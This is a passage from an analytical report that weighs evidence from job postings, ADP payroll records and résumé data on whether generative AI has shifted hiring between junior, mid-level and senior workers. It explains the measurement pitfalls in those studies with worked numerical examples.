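Hosseini and Lichtinger call the lowest two of Revelio's seven levels junior and everyone from associate upward senior. With that grouping, the adopting firm in the example goes from 40 junior and 60 "senior" hires to 30 and 40, and the log ratio rises by only 0.12. If the firm had also raised its true senior hires from 20 to 25, the results would not have shown that mid-level hiring halved, because the ratio of 30 to 45 is the same as 40 to 60.

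Studies commonly divide jobs into just two levels of seniority. The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) uses a data vendor's division of postings into junior and senior, and Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) separates the lowest two levels from the other five. The New York Fed found no clear divergence between junior and senior postings in highly exposed occupations. This counts against a collapse in demand specific to juniors, but employers could still have moved from mid-level to senior staff within the upper group. Two groups are a reasonable choice for studying whether AI hurts juniors, which was the aim of both studies, but researchers can't use them to test a claim about mid-level workers.

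*AI Is Already Eroding Wages* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2025) groups the same seven levels into junior (the lowest two), mid-level (the next two) and senior (the top three). In the average firm in its main panel, mid-level and senior staff each make up about 20 percent of employment, so a 10 percent fall in one group and a 10 percent rise in the other would cancel out if the two were merged. The mid-level group still combines associates with managers, whereas the engineers that participants at the Utah retreat were worried about mostly implement specifications rather than manage. A finer division would be better, although it would leave fewer hires in each group.

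### What a full test requires

A full test would start by counting outside hires by rank within the same firm and occupation. If a bank stops hiring mid-level accountants and starts hiring junior data analysts, the junior share of its hires rises, although it has not replaced one rank with another in either occupation. Comparisons between firms are misleading for a similar reason. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's sample, AI-adopting firms average about 546 employees, of whom 41 percent are junior, while other firms average 108 employees, of whom 55 percent are junior. Anyone who compared their staffing at a single date would mistake a difference between large and small firms for an effect of AI.

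The researcher also has to show that the firm adopted AI before it changed its hiring. Otherwise, a firm that bought AI tools because it could not find enough mid-level staff would look like one where AI had reduced demand for such staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger count a firm as an adopter from its first posting for a "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work. They searched almost 200 million postings for AI-related keywords, then used a language model to pick out about 132,000 that described such a job. Of 281,111 firms, 10,433 qualified as adopters.

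Advertising for an AI integrator is a sensible sign that a firm uses AI, and the paper found that workers at firms that did so also began to mention AI more often in their online profiles. But a firm may start using AI long before it advertises, or only several quarters afterward. Some firms never advertise because their employees just start using ChatGPT. These firms are in the comparison group, which probably makes any measured effect too small.

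A harder problem is that firms may cut hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest. The cut then comes before adoption and appears in the data as a pre-trend, which researchers normally treat as a sign that something other than AI is responsible. Revelio Labs tracks exposure and adoption separately, partly for this reason. Azar and colleagues do not use firm-level adoption dates. They score each firm's exposure by its mix of occupations in October 2022 and compare more and less exposed firms before and after ChatGPT's release. A firm's later decisions cannot change its score, but the method does not show which firms used AI, and the estimate also includes the effect of any other shock that hit exposed firms at about the same time.

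Outside hires are only one way to fill a post, so the test must also follow promotions and exits. For mid-level staff, the identity from the first section becomes

mid-level staff at the end = mid-level staff at the start + outside hires + promotions from junior − promotions to senior − exits.

Demotions and moves between occupations would add further terms. Researchers can estimate most of these flows from résumés that list every position and its dates. Hosseini and Lichtinger count someone as a hire if they came from another firm or had no previous job, and as promoted if they previously held a lower-ranking position at the same firm.

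Pay data help show whether a rise in junior hiring comes from demand or supply. If firms want more juniors, junior hiring and junior pay should both rise relative to mid-level. If there are simply more graduates looking for work, junior hiring may rise while junior pay falls. Starting pay is the relevant measure because the salaries of existing staff adjust slowly, but résumés rarely include it. Revelio takes some salaries from postings, visa-related applications and websites where workers report their own pay, and predicts the rest from job title, seniority, employer, location, tenure and year.

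Predicted salary is a poor check on rank when rank is used to predict it. The prediction also smooths over changes at individual firms, which the test needs to detect. Azar and colleagues show that average pay in these data closely follows official wage statistics, with a correlation above 0.9 across years. This suggests the data are reliable for overall trends, but not necessarily for the gap between junior and mid-level pay, because the official statistics don't break pay down by rank.

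Testing the claim also requires separating AI skill from youth and low cost. A firm that hires juniors because they are cheaper would show the same hires by rank as one that values their fluency with AI. Researchers could compare juniors who have AI skills with juniors who don't, and with mid-level applicants who do, but the available records are thin. People can list AI tools or certificates on their profiles, but only about 42 percent of the US positions that Hosseini and Lichtinger examined for 2021 to 2025 have any description. An experienced engineer who uses AI agents every day may not have updated her profile since she got the job. Results from practical tests in job interviews would be much better evidence, but employers rarely share them.

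### Changes that imitate or hide the shift

Faster promotion can look like a shift toward junior hiring. Suppose the adopting firm in the example used to fill 50 mid-level posts a year, 40 with outside hires and 10 by promoting juniors. Now it hires 20 from outside and promotes 30. The hiring data still give a triple difference of 0.41, but the firm fills as many mid-level posts as before, with more promotions and fewer outside hires. Headcounts can mislead in the opposite direction, because a firm that hires more juniors but promotes them after one year instead of three may end up with fewer juniors.

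A change in job titles can look like a shift from mid-level to junior hiring. If a firm starts advertising its mid-level engineering job as "associate engineer" and a classifier counts that as junior, recorded junior hires rise and mid-level hires fall, although the same kind of person does the same work. Title changes can also hide a real shift. Azar and colleagues found that a smaller share of people starting mid-level positions at exposed firms had college degrees, and suggest that some firms now give mid-level titles to people who would previously have held junior ones. If so, a move toward less experienced workers would look like strong mid-level hiring.

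A researcher can look for retitling by checking whether the workers who hold each title have changed. Hosseini and Lichtinger compared the words in job titles and the average experience of junior and senior workers at firms that adopted AI and firms that did not. They found no meaningful change in the words around ChatGPT's release, and the only difference in experience was a small one among senior workers. This makes it unlikely that firms reclassified many jobs between junior and senior. It is weaker evidence about reclassification between mid-level and senior, because the study counts both as senior. Job content can also change while the title and the worker's experience stay the same. Revelio Labs reports that most of the recent change in what people do at work has happened within occupations.

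Laid-off mid-level applicants can reverse the result. Suppose 10 of the adopting firm's 30 junior hires are mid-level engineers who lost their jobs elsewhere and accepted a lower title. The firm still hired 30 juniors and 20 mid-level staff by title, but by experience it hired 20 juniors and 30 mid-level staff, which changes the triple difference from 0.41 to −0.41. The firm might welcome experienced people at junior salaries, but data on titles would make it look as if it prefers juniors.

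If these applicants accept mid-level jobs at lower pay, mid-level hiring may hold up even as firms' demand for mid-level work weakens. Displaced juniors who apply for mid-level jobs can have a similar effect. Azar and colleagues offer this explanation, along with faster promotion, for their finding that exposed firms created relatively more mid-level positions while starting pay for them fell. The number of hires alone would suggest strong demand for mid-level staff, but the fall in pay casts doubt on that. A researcher would need to know each new hire's previous job, rank and salary to choose between the explanations.

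### The faults of job postings

Job postings are public and describe what employers want, but some are for jobs the employer doesn't intend to fill. Fortune (2026) cites a career site's survey in which 40 percent of employers said they had advertised at least one such job during 2024. The share of postings that were fake could be much smaller, since the survey counted employers rather than postings.

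In a letter to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Senator Gallego (2026) asked whether these "ghost jobs" also distort its monthly survey of job openings, and cited a persistent gap of 30 percent between openings and hires. A gap of that size can arise even if every vacancy is genuine, because openings are counted on one day, whereas hires are counted over a month. If employers fill 100 posts a month and each stays open for 1.3 months, there will be 130 openings on any given day.

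Duplicate listings can also distort the count. The data that the New York Fed used combine listings from company websites, job boards and sites that copy from both. Vendors try to remove repeats, but an employer who reposts an unfilled job with new wording may appear to have a second vacancy. Recruitment agencies also advertise for other firms, which is why Hosseini and Lichtinger dropped the 1 percent of firms with the most postings per hire. But a company may also hire 20 graduates through a single posting. If employers repost hard-to-fill senior jobs and hire juniors in batches, postings will exaggerate senior hiring relative to junior hiring.

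The number of postings per hire has also risen for six years, according to Revelio Labs, which matched postings with outside hires over the following five months at the same company and in the same state, role and seniority level. The rise began before ChatGPT, so generative AI cannot be the only cause.

*Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment that tested what happens when employers can have AI write their job postings. An earlier draft, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), describes the design. In June and July 2023, an online marketplace for remote work randomly offered some new employers an AI-written first draft of their posting. The sample included 181,962 employers, and about three-quarters of those who received the offer accepted it.

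Employers with the offer were 19 percent more likely to post a job and spent 44 percent less time writing the post, but they made no more hires. Each posting was therefore about 16 percent less likely to lead to a hire, and a researcher who counted postings would have wrongly concluded that hiring had risen. Wiles and Horton found that the additional postings came from employers who were less serious about hiring.

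The effect may be smaller at established companies. According to the Wiles and Horton draft, only 25 percent of first-time employers on the site finished a posting they had started, compared with 92 percent of those who had posted before, so AI had much more room to raise the completion rate among newcomers. Large firms also usually need a budget and a manager's approval before they advertise. But the experiment used a 2023 model, and recruiters now have much better tools.

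AI drafting also affects the information that researchers use to assign rank. MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* explains that an employer who once would have asked for a programmer with at least four years' experience in particular languages might now publish a generic request for a go-getter with a software background. Without the experience requirement, a classifier has less information about rank. AI drafts can also add requirements. In one case, an employer asked for a spreadsheet that tracked how often a search term appeared in business media, and the AI's draft added attention to detail and time management to the required skills. AI drafting could therefore account for some of the rise in "human" skills that PwC finds in postings, although nobody has measured how much.

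AI distorts the comparison between junior and mid-level hiring if it inflates postings by a larger percentage at one rank than at the other. If it adds 19 percent to junior postings alone, perhaps because they are easier to write from a template, the log ratio of junior to mid-level postings rises by 0.17 with no extra hires, which is more than 40 percent of the shift in the worked example. Comparing AI-adopting firms with other firms will not remove this error if the adopters are also the ones that use AI to write their postings.

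## The employment gap among young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records avoid the main fault of job postings because they include only people an employer is paying. The largest payroll study of AI and jobs so far is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the source of the 19 percent gap among young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues first released it in August 2025 and published their latest revision a year later. Their records show each worker's age, job title and base pay but not rank, so they provide only indirect evidence for or against the claim about mid-level staff.

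### Who is in the data

ADP processes payroll for US firms that together employ more than 26 million people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the records of firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers under 70 each month. Because the set of firms is fixed, new ADP clients do not add to the headcount. For comparisons that need a longer history before ChatGPT, the researchers use a smaller set of firms present since January 2018.

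ADP sorts jobs into more than 7,000 standard titles, such as "search engine optimization specialist", and matches each title to an official occupation. The researchers use GPT-4's β rating of each occupation to divide the occupations into fifths by exposure. The least exposed fifth includes freight handlers, housekeepers and plumbers, and the middle fifth includes nurses, schoolteachers and truck drivers. The second most exposed fifth includes lawyers, financial analysts and many kinds of managers. The most exposed fifth includes customer service representatives, accountants, software developers and receptionists.

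The fifths contain similar numbers of occupations but very different numbers of workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the main results every month and largely follows the study's method, puts 38.3 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth and only 6.4 percent in the least exposed. A comparison of these two fifths therefore depends on a small group of workers, mostly in manual jobs. The 19 percent figure depends less on this group because it compares the two most exposed fifths with the other three.

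### How the 19 percent gap arises

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths. In the other three it rose by about 10 percent. If the exposed group had grown as fast as the rest, it would have reached 1.10 times its starting size, but it reached only 0.89:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81, or 19 percent below.

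Of every 1,000 young workers employed in November 2022, about 570 were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and 430 were in less exposed ones. By June 2026 the exposed group had shrunk to about 507 and the less exposed group had grown to 473. The total was 980, which matches the 2 percent fall that Brynjolfsson and colleagues report for the age group. If the exposed group had grown by 10 percent, as the less exposed group did, it would have reached 627. The gap is therefore 120 jobs, although the exposed group lost only 63.

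This way of measuring the gap can overstate displacement. Some of the 43 additional workers in less exposed jobs may be people who would otherwise have become programmers or accountants. They widen the gap twice, by reducing employment in the exposed group and increasing it in the other. If 20 of the 43 had switched, less exposed employment would otherwise have grown by about 5 percent, and the gap would be about 16 percent.

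The fall in employment among young workers hardly shows in total employment, which rose by about 6 percent at the firms in the sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall among them has little effect on the total.

The decline continued into the summer. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly note from ADP's research arm, reported that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3 percent lower in June 2026 than a year earlier and 3 percent lower in July, the 34th consecutive month of year-on-year decline. A single smaller fall is weak evidence that the trend is turning, particularly because the dashboard's set of firms changes slightly each month.

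### Why earlier versions gave 13 and 16 percent

The first version of the study reported a relative decline of 13 percent, with data to July 2025. In November 2025, with data to September, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported 16 percent. Both figures come from a different calculation than the 19 percent figure, so the three do not form a single series.

The regression estimates compare more and less exposed jobs within the same firm and remove anything that affects the whole firm in a given month. Suppose a bank halves its hiring in every occupation because its profits have fallen. The regression removes the effect of that cut, but a simple headcount includes it, so the headcount gap widens if most of the bank's young staff have exposed jobs. The 19 percent gap comes from a simple headcount comparison. By that measure, the gap widened by 4 percentage points in 11 months, from 15 percent in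 July 2025.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they now emphasize the headcount measure because it requires no modeling choices. That is reasonable, but the firm-adjusted results have also become less stable. When they apply the August 2025 version's firm-selection rules to the current data, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth is less than half its original size and no longer distinguishable from zero. In the second most exposed fifth, the decline is about 12 percent and still statistically significant. They trace the instability mainly to changes in how they assign workers to occupations. The within-firm evidence still points to a decline, but its size in the most exposed jobs is quite uncertain.

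### What happened to older workers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared age groups by calculating how much employment changed in each occupation between November 2022 and June 2026. The table shows the change in the two most exposed fifths of occupations relative to the least exposed, in percentage points, at firms present since 2018. Standard errors are in parentheses, and the estimates do not control for other differences between occupations.

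| Age | Most exposed fifth | Second most exposed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 (3.6) | −14.5 (4.1) |
| 26–30 | −4.8 (3.3) | −6.4 (3.2) |
| 31–34 | −1.4 (3.0) | −4.5 (2.8) |
| 35–40 | +0.1 (3.1) | +0.3 (2.6) |
| 41–49 | +3.1 (3.2) | +6.5 (3.0) |
| 50 and over | −0.9 (2.9) | +1.5 (2.7) |

In the most exposed fifth, only the estimate for 22-to-25-year-olds is clearly different from zero. A fall at ages 26 to 30 is also possible, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 11 points to a rise of about 2. In the larger sample, which covers firms present since 2021, the estimate for the same ages is −7.4 points with a standard error of 2.8, which is distinguishable from zero. At ages 31 to 34 it is −3.0 points and could easily be chance. The decline seems to fade over the late twenties and early thirties rather than stop at 26. Stanford Digital Economy Lab likewise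 finds a weaker version of the pattern up to age 34.

The same pattern appears within software development, the occupation that prompted the worry about mid-level engineers. The dashboard shows that employment fell sharply among developers aged 22 to 25, fell modestly in the next-youngest groups, and grew among older developers. Among customer service representatives, employment fell in the two youngest groups and grew in all the others.

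Exposed occupations lost far fewer workers around age 30 than at 23, the opposite of what we would expect if AI affected mid-level staff first. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations, employment rose by about 10 percent. This is strong evidence against the idea that firms across the economy are replacing mid-career workers with young ones.

The age data is weaker evidence about rank. The organizers of the Swiss retreat worried most about engineers with seven to ten years' experience, who would be roughly 29 to 32 if they started work at 22. That splits them between two age groups, which also include juniors who started late and people in senior posts. If firms replaced mid-level engineers with senior ones of the same age, the age data would show no change.

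When firms cut hiring, headcounts also fall more slowly among older workers. Suppose that 40 of every 100 young workers leave the group each year, through job separations or by aging out, and firms hire 40 replacements. Among 100 mid-career workers, 12 leave and 12 arrive. If firms cut hiring by a fifth in both groups and departure rates stay the same, three years later 84 young workers remain but about 94 mid-career ones. The same cut in hiring looks more than twice as severe among the young. In the real data, almost everyone in the 22-to-25 group in June 2026 was too young to belong to it when ChatGPT came out, so its headcount reflects recent hiring much more than that of any older group.

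Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some evidence that this is not the whole explanation. Firms in their sample cut hiring of young workers in exposed occupations below the level needed to keep their number steady, but did not do so for other groups. A cut in mid-level hiring could still be hidden within an age group, and only data with job ranks could reveal it.

### Hiring, separations and pay

To find out why young workers' employment fell, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire when a worker appeared at a firm where she had not been the month before, and a separation when a worker disappeared from one. They totaled hires and separations separately over twelve months and divided each total by the group's headcount at the start of that period.

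Since 2022, hiring and separation rates have fallen at all ages and levels of exposure. Economists call this a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market, and it is hardest on people who don't yet have a job. Among young workers, the drop in separations was no smaller in highly exposed jobs than in jobs with little exposure. If firms were dismissing young staff because of AI, separations in exposed jobs should have risen, or at least fallen less. The difference is in hiring, where a gap between the most and least exposed occupations opened after 2022. Movement between age groups and between occupations does not explain the employment gap, since the rates of both hardly changed.

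Hiring may have fallen partly because fewer young workers quit, leaving firms with fewer vacancies to fill. But that should reduce hires and separations by similar amounts and leave employment roughly unchanged, whereas employment fell. Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed also found in household survey data that the decline in employment comes mainly from fewer people entering work from outside the labor force, not from layoffs. A possible exception is a study of California unemployment claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, that suggests higher layoff rates among exposed college-educated workers.

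Base pay has changed much less than employment. Real starting pay for young hires shows no obvious relationship with exposure, while for older hires it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. If employers preferred AI-native juniors, young workers' starting pay should have risen relative to older workers', so this small difference fits the rival account better. Among people who stayed with the same employer, however, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs, and not only for the young.

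Software developers are a partial exception. After ChatGPT's release, pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, which could mean that firms valued AI-fluent juniors more. The gap has since narrowed, and young developers' employment fell sharply over the same period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have stopped hiring lower-paid young engineers, which would raise the group's average pay even if no one got a raise. The pay data also leave out bonuses and equity, which are a large part of pay in many exposed jobs.

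### Automating and complementary use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies AI conversations as automating or augmenting, to test whether employment growth varies with how people use AI. They call augmenting use "complementary". For each occupation, they measure the share of automating use, the share of complementary use and the total amount of use, then estimate how employment growth varies with each while holding the other two constant.

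Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment growth was 9.8 percentage points lower in occupations with one standard deviation more automating use. The gap was 3.6 points at ages 26 to 30, 1.7 at 31 to 34, and smaller still in each older group. Only the first two estimates are statistically significant. Complementary use made no clear difference for young workers, with a coefficient of +1.6 points and a standard error of 2.1. For workers aged 41 to 49, the coefficient is +2.4 points and statistically significant.

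When the analysis uses more recent conversations, which include business use, the automation effect is 8.4 points for the youngest group, 4.1 for ages 26 to 30, and 1.8 for ages 35 to 40. The effect at ages 35 to 40 is small but statistically significant, so mid-career workers in jobs that people automate with Claude may be losing some ground too.

The age pattern is useful evidence because a general slump in office work would not obviously hit automated occupations harder than the rest. But the classification is crude. In the March 2025 data, general maintenance workers rank among the occupations with the most complementary use, alongside chief executives and registered nurses. Many of those maintenance conversations may come from people doing their own home repairs. The two-fifths of occupations with the lowest complementary shares have hardly any Claude use, so the measure partly reflects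 whether people use AI for those tasks at all. This problem is less serious because Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they dropped occupations with little use.

To test the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge, the researchers also had a language model read ADP's 7,514 job titles and descriptions and score each job from 1 to 10 on how much it relies on each kind. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge. Mid-career and older workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. Both results match the rival account's predictions, but the codified score is hard to separate from education, because occupations that require textbook knowledge also tend to require a degree. After the researchers adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the result for young workers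 is no longer significant, while the result for experienced workers remains.

The researchers cannot tell whether the firms that cut young workers were the ones using AI, because ADP removes firms' names from the data. Instead, they grouped states by Claude use relative to the size of the labor force. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states with the heaviest use, and fell least in the states with the lightest use. This pattern is suggestive at best, because states that use a lot of AI also differ in other ways, including how many technology firms they have.

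### Limits of the payroll study

ADP has no job title for about 30 percent of the workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill in a missing occupation from the worker's last recorded one or, if there is none, from the next one. They conclude that their results do not depend on this choice. The decline does appear with or without it, but its size varies. With their preferred method, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12 percent. It fell by 7 percent when they filled gaps only from earlier records, and by 8 percent when they left the gaps unfilled.

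The difference probably arises because filling gaps from later records can add workers to the 2022 count but not to the June 2026 count, which has no later records yet. That makes employment growth look weaker. It should do the same in less exposed occupations, so the 19 percent gap is probably less distorted than the 12 percent fall.

The sample also includes only firms that survived and stayed with ADP for more than five years. Their total employment grew by 6.3 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, about twice as fast as US payroll employment. Manufacturers, wholesalers and large firms are overrepresented, and very few firms have under ten employees. The pattern looks similar when the researchers let firms enter and leave the sample, but a graduate who joined a new company that doesn't use ADP is still missing from the data. If enough young people did this, part of the measured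 decline would be a shift to employers outside the data.

The American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual survey of US households, shows a much smaller gap than the ADP data. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth (95 percent confidence interval of 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more). The gap in the ADP data was 13.2 points over a comparable period.

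The two sources show similar gaps in professional services, information and finance, 23 points in the ADP data and 21 in the survey. But in education, health care and public administration, the ADP data show the most exposed young workers doing 7 points worse than the least exposed, while the survey shows them doing about 25 points better.

The ADP sample has relatively more young workers in finance and professional services and fewer in health and education, but this explains little of the discrepancy. Averaging the ADP sector gaps using the survey's mix of sectors reduces the overall gap only from about 13 to 11 points. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the 2024 survey, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that counting respondents without weights gives a gap of 4.7 points instead of 2.2. Most of the discrepancy remains unexplained. The result is therefore best supported for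 white-collar industries, and the evidence does not justify applying the 19 percent figure to all young American workers.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) leave open whether AI is responsible for the gap, writing in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, "We cannot yet answer that question definitively." Among other reasons, the gap shrinks when they account for education, and exposed occupations were already on a different path before ChatGPT.

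### A check in administrative records

The most useful independent check comes from the Census Bureau's Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which Tucker (2026) used in *You're (not) Hired*. These data come from employers' administrative records rather than one company's clients, so they are much less vulnerable to survivorship bias.

These records contain no occupations, so Tucker measured the exposure of industries instead. He sorted state-industry pairs into fifths by exposure and tracked employment among workers aged 22 to 24 before and after ChatGPT's release. In the most exposed fifth, their regression-adjusted employment fell by 12 percent over ten quarters, mainly because hiring dropped, while young employment in less exposed industries remained stable. A few sectors dominate the most exposed fifth, but he found the same association between exposure and weaker young employment across most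 of the economy.

The 12 percent is close to the 15 percent Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate for July 2025, but the two figures measure different things. With an industry score, a bank's programmers and security guards get the same exposure score, while a hospital's programmers get the hospital's lower one. This probably weakens any measured link with AI. The studies' agreement on the direction of the change and the role of hiring matters more than their similar percentages.

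Tucker also found that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025. However, the hiring rate is hires divided by employment, and employment had fallen, so the same rate meant fewer hires. For example, an industry that has 1,000 young workers and hires 200 a quarter has a hiring rate of 20 percent. If employment drops to 880, hiring 176 gives the same rate, but 24 fewer people get a job each quarter. The recovery therefore suggests that the group was no longer shrinking as quickly, but it doesn't show that the lost jobs had returned.

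Tucker compared young workers with older workers in the same industries to separate a problem specific to the young from an industry-wide slump. Job gains and replacement hires among young workers dropped abruptly relative to older workers when ChatGPT came out. This is evidence against the idea that employers in exposed industries turned away from mid-career staff first, although it again concerns age, not rank. His triple-difference estimates also give some evidence that trends shifted earlier, around the start of the pandemic.

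The abrupt timing is hard to explain. Few firms could have reorganized entry-level work around ChatGPT within months of its release, when it made frequent mistakes. Some may have frozen hiring because they expected AI to do the work later, or something else may have happened at about the same time. The payroll data suggest a slower start. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, a February 2026 update by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, with the broadest set of controls, the declines in exposed occupations become statistically significant only in 2024. The update also found that causes other than AI probably explain the earlier declines.

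## Hiring by seniority inside firms

Payroll records show that employment of young workers weakened in occupations exposed to AI, but they don't include workers' rank or whether their employers used AI. Several research teams have data on one or both. None finds that juniors gained at the expense of mid-level staff, and the only team that tracks junior, mid-level and senior positions separately finds a shift from junior to mid-level positions.

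### Firms that advertise for AI integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger follow 65 million US workers at more than 280,000 firms through their online résumés, from 2015 to early 2025. They count a firm as an adopter if it ever advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Junior employment at adopters and at other firms moved in parallel until the end of 2022. It then dropped at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower than if it had followed the trend at other firms. Employment above junior rank grew faster at adopters than at other firms from 2015 on, with no break in the trend after ChatGPT's release.

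A triple difference that compares juniors with higher-ranked staff in the same firm and quarter also gives a decline of about 9 percent, even after controlling for anything that affects all juniors in an industry. The decline was steepest in occupations where AI is most useful. Between late 2022 and early 2025, adopters' junior employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7 percent relative to the least exposed ones, again compared with other firms. By the same comparison, employment in higher ranks kept rising. Junior employment fell most among graduates of mid-tier universities and less among graduates of the most and least prestigious ones.

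The decline in junior employment came from reduced hiring. Relative to other firms, AI adopters hired 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter from 2023 onward, and 1.1 fewer juniors left per quarter. Promotions out of junior rank rose too little to explain the decline.

Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI as about 80 percent, which overstates the change at those firms. They divide the drop of 4.0 junior hires per quarter by 5.06, the average number of junior hires before 2023 across all firms in the sample, most of which are small and never adopted AI. Adopters hire about 30 people per quarter, roughly half of them juniors, so four fewer junior hires is a drop of closer to 25 percent.

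The employment figures also fit a 25 percent cut in hiring better than an 80 percent cut. Four fewer hires and one fewer departure each quarter leave a firm with about three fewer juniors per quarter, or about 17 fewer after six quarters. The average adopter employs roughly 225 juniors, so its junior staff would shrink by about 8 percent, close to the 9 percent in the main estimate. An 80 percent cut in hiring would have shrunk it by nearly 30 percent.

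The main weakness is that adopters are unusual firms. They are larger and have a higher share of senior staff, and 24 percent of them are in the information industry, compared with 6 percent of other firms. About 47 percent of their juniors work in highly exposed occupations, compared with 22 percent elsewhere. A slump in technology hiring or a rise in interest rates could therefore have hit adopters harder. To check the effect of interest rates, Hosseini and Lichtinger looked at how firms responded to unexpected rate changes between 2015 and 2021. Junior employment did not fall more at future adopters than at other firms. This is somewhat reassuring, although no rate increases in those years resembled those of 2022 and 2023.

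The timing also raises doubt about whether AI adoption caused the decline. The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, but before then only about 30 firms a month were posting their first advertisement for an AI integrator. In the 9 percent estimate, a firm counts as an adopter for the whole period, even if it first advertised in 2025.

Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore also aligned firms by their own adoption dates. Junior employment held steady for two years before adoption, began to fall about two quarters after it, and was 8 percent lower after two years. This is better evidence that AI had an effect, but it is hard to reconcile with the 9 percent gap. By mid-2024, when the gap had reached that size, most of the adopters had either first advertised within the past year or not advertised yet. If junior employment falls only after a firm adopts AI, the gap should have been much smaller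 by then. Something else these firms have in common probably explains part of the gap.

In the same paper, Hosseini and Lichtinger directly tested whether juniors are taking over more experienced workers' tasks. They used a language model to match 355,013 postings from 1,000 firms to O\*NET's list of tasks, then compared how the content of postings changed at adopters and at other firms after ChatGPT's release. Tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' junior postings, by roughly 4 percent for each standard deviation of exposure, but this estimate is only marginally significant.

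If adopters were giving juniors work that used to go to experienced staff, tasks once typical of higher-ranked postings should have become more common in junior ones. The estimate is a fall of about 1 percent per standard deviation, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a fall of 7 percent to a rise of 5 percent. This makes a large transfer of tasks to juniors unlikely. It also makes it harder to attribute to AI adoption PwC's finding that entry-level postings increasingly ask for senior skills. It doesn't contradict that finding, because a change at all employers would cancel out in the comparison.

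### Three ranks instead of two

Hosseini and Lichtinger combine mid-level and senior staff, so they cannot detect a shift between junior and mid-level staff. Azar and colleagues also use data from Revelio Labs, but they separate junior, mid-level and senior staff. They compare the four-fifths of firms most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, before and after ChatGPT's release.

In 2024, the junior share of new positions at exposed firms was 4 percent lower than the comparison would predict, and the mid-level share was higher by about the same amount. These appear to be percentage points, judging by the paper's charts. In the average firm, 68 percent of new positions are junior and 18 percent are mid-level, so a four-point shift would make the shares about 64 and 22 percent. The ratio of junior to mid-level positions would fall from about 3.7 to 2.9, a log change of roughly −0.26.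 A shift from mid-level to junior hiring would give a positive figure, like the 0.41 in the earlier worked example.

New positions seem to include promotions as well as outside hires, so some of the shift may come from juniors moving up. Promotions from junior to mid-level rose at exposed firms in 2023 and 2024, but the increase had disappeared by 2025.

Average starting pay in new positions at exposed firms fell by 4.5 percent relative to the least exposed firms. It fell by 6.3 percent for juniors and 5.9 percent for mid-level staff, and held steady or rose for seniors. The decline was largest in the information industry, at about 13 percent, while education and health care showed no clear change.

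Azar and colleagues attribute the combination of more mid-level positions and lower mid-level pay to a growing supply of mid-level workers. But average pay can also fall because different people are getting the jobs. Consider a firm that used to fill ten mid-level posts a year at $90,000 each. It now fills twelve, nine with the same kind of people at $90,000 and three with less experienced people at $70,000. The average starting salary is then

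(9 × $90,000 + 3 × $70,000) ÷ 12 = $85,000,

or 5.6 percent lower than before. Mid-level hiring has risen by a fifth according to job titles, yet the firm hires fewer experienced people than it used to and pays them the same. The drop in the share of graduates among people starting mid-level jobs is consistent with this explanation. The higher mid-level share therefore doesn't show that firms want more experienced mid-level staff. It only shows that they are not replacing mid-level titles with junior ones.

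The pay figures are also less reliable than the figures on positions. The vendor has observed salaries for only about 200 million of roughly 450 million positions and predicts the rest, and the strong correlation with official wage statistics is based on just 11 annual averages. The relative decline is partly due to starting pay growing faster after 2022 in the least exposed occupations, which include cooks and drivers. Azar and colleagues weight firms to balance industry and size, but a shortage of manual workers could still widen the gap.

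Even taken at face value, the pay results don't support the idea that firms value AI-native juniors more highly than mid-level staff, because pay fell by about the same amount for both groups. The results do suggest that mid-level staff are under pressure too, which studies that compare only two ranks miss.

### What happened when firms bought Copilot

The worry about mid-level staff began in software engineering. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts code, sells an AI coding assistant called Copilot and has records of which firms bought it. Two teams have linked these records to hiring data and reached opposite conclusions.

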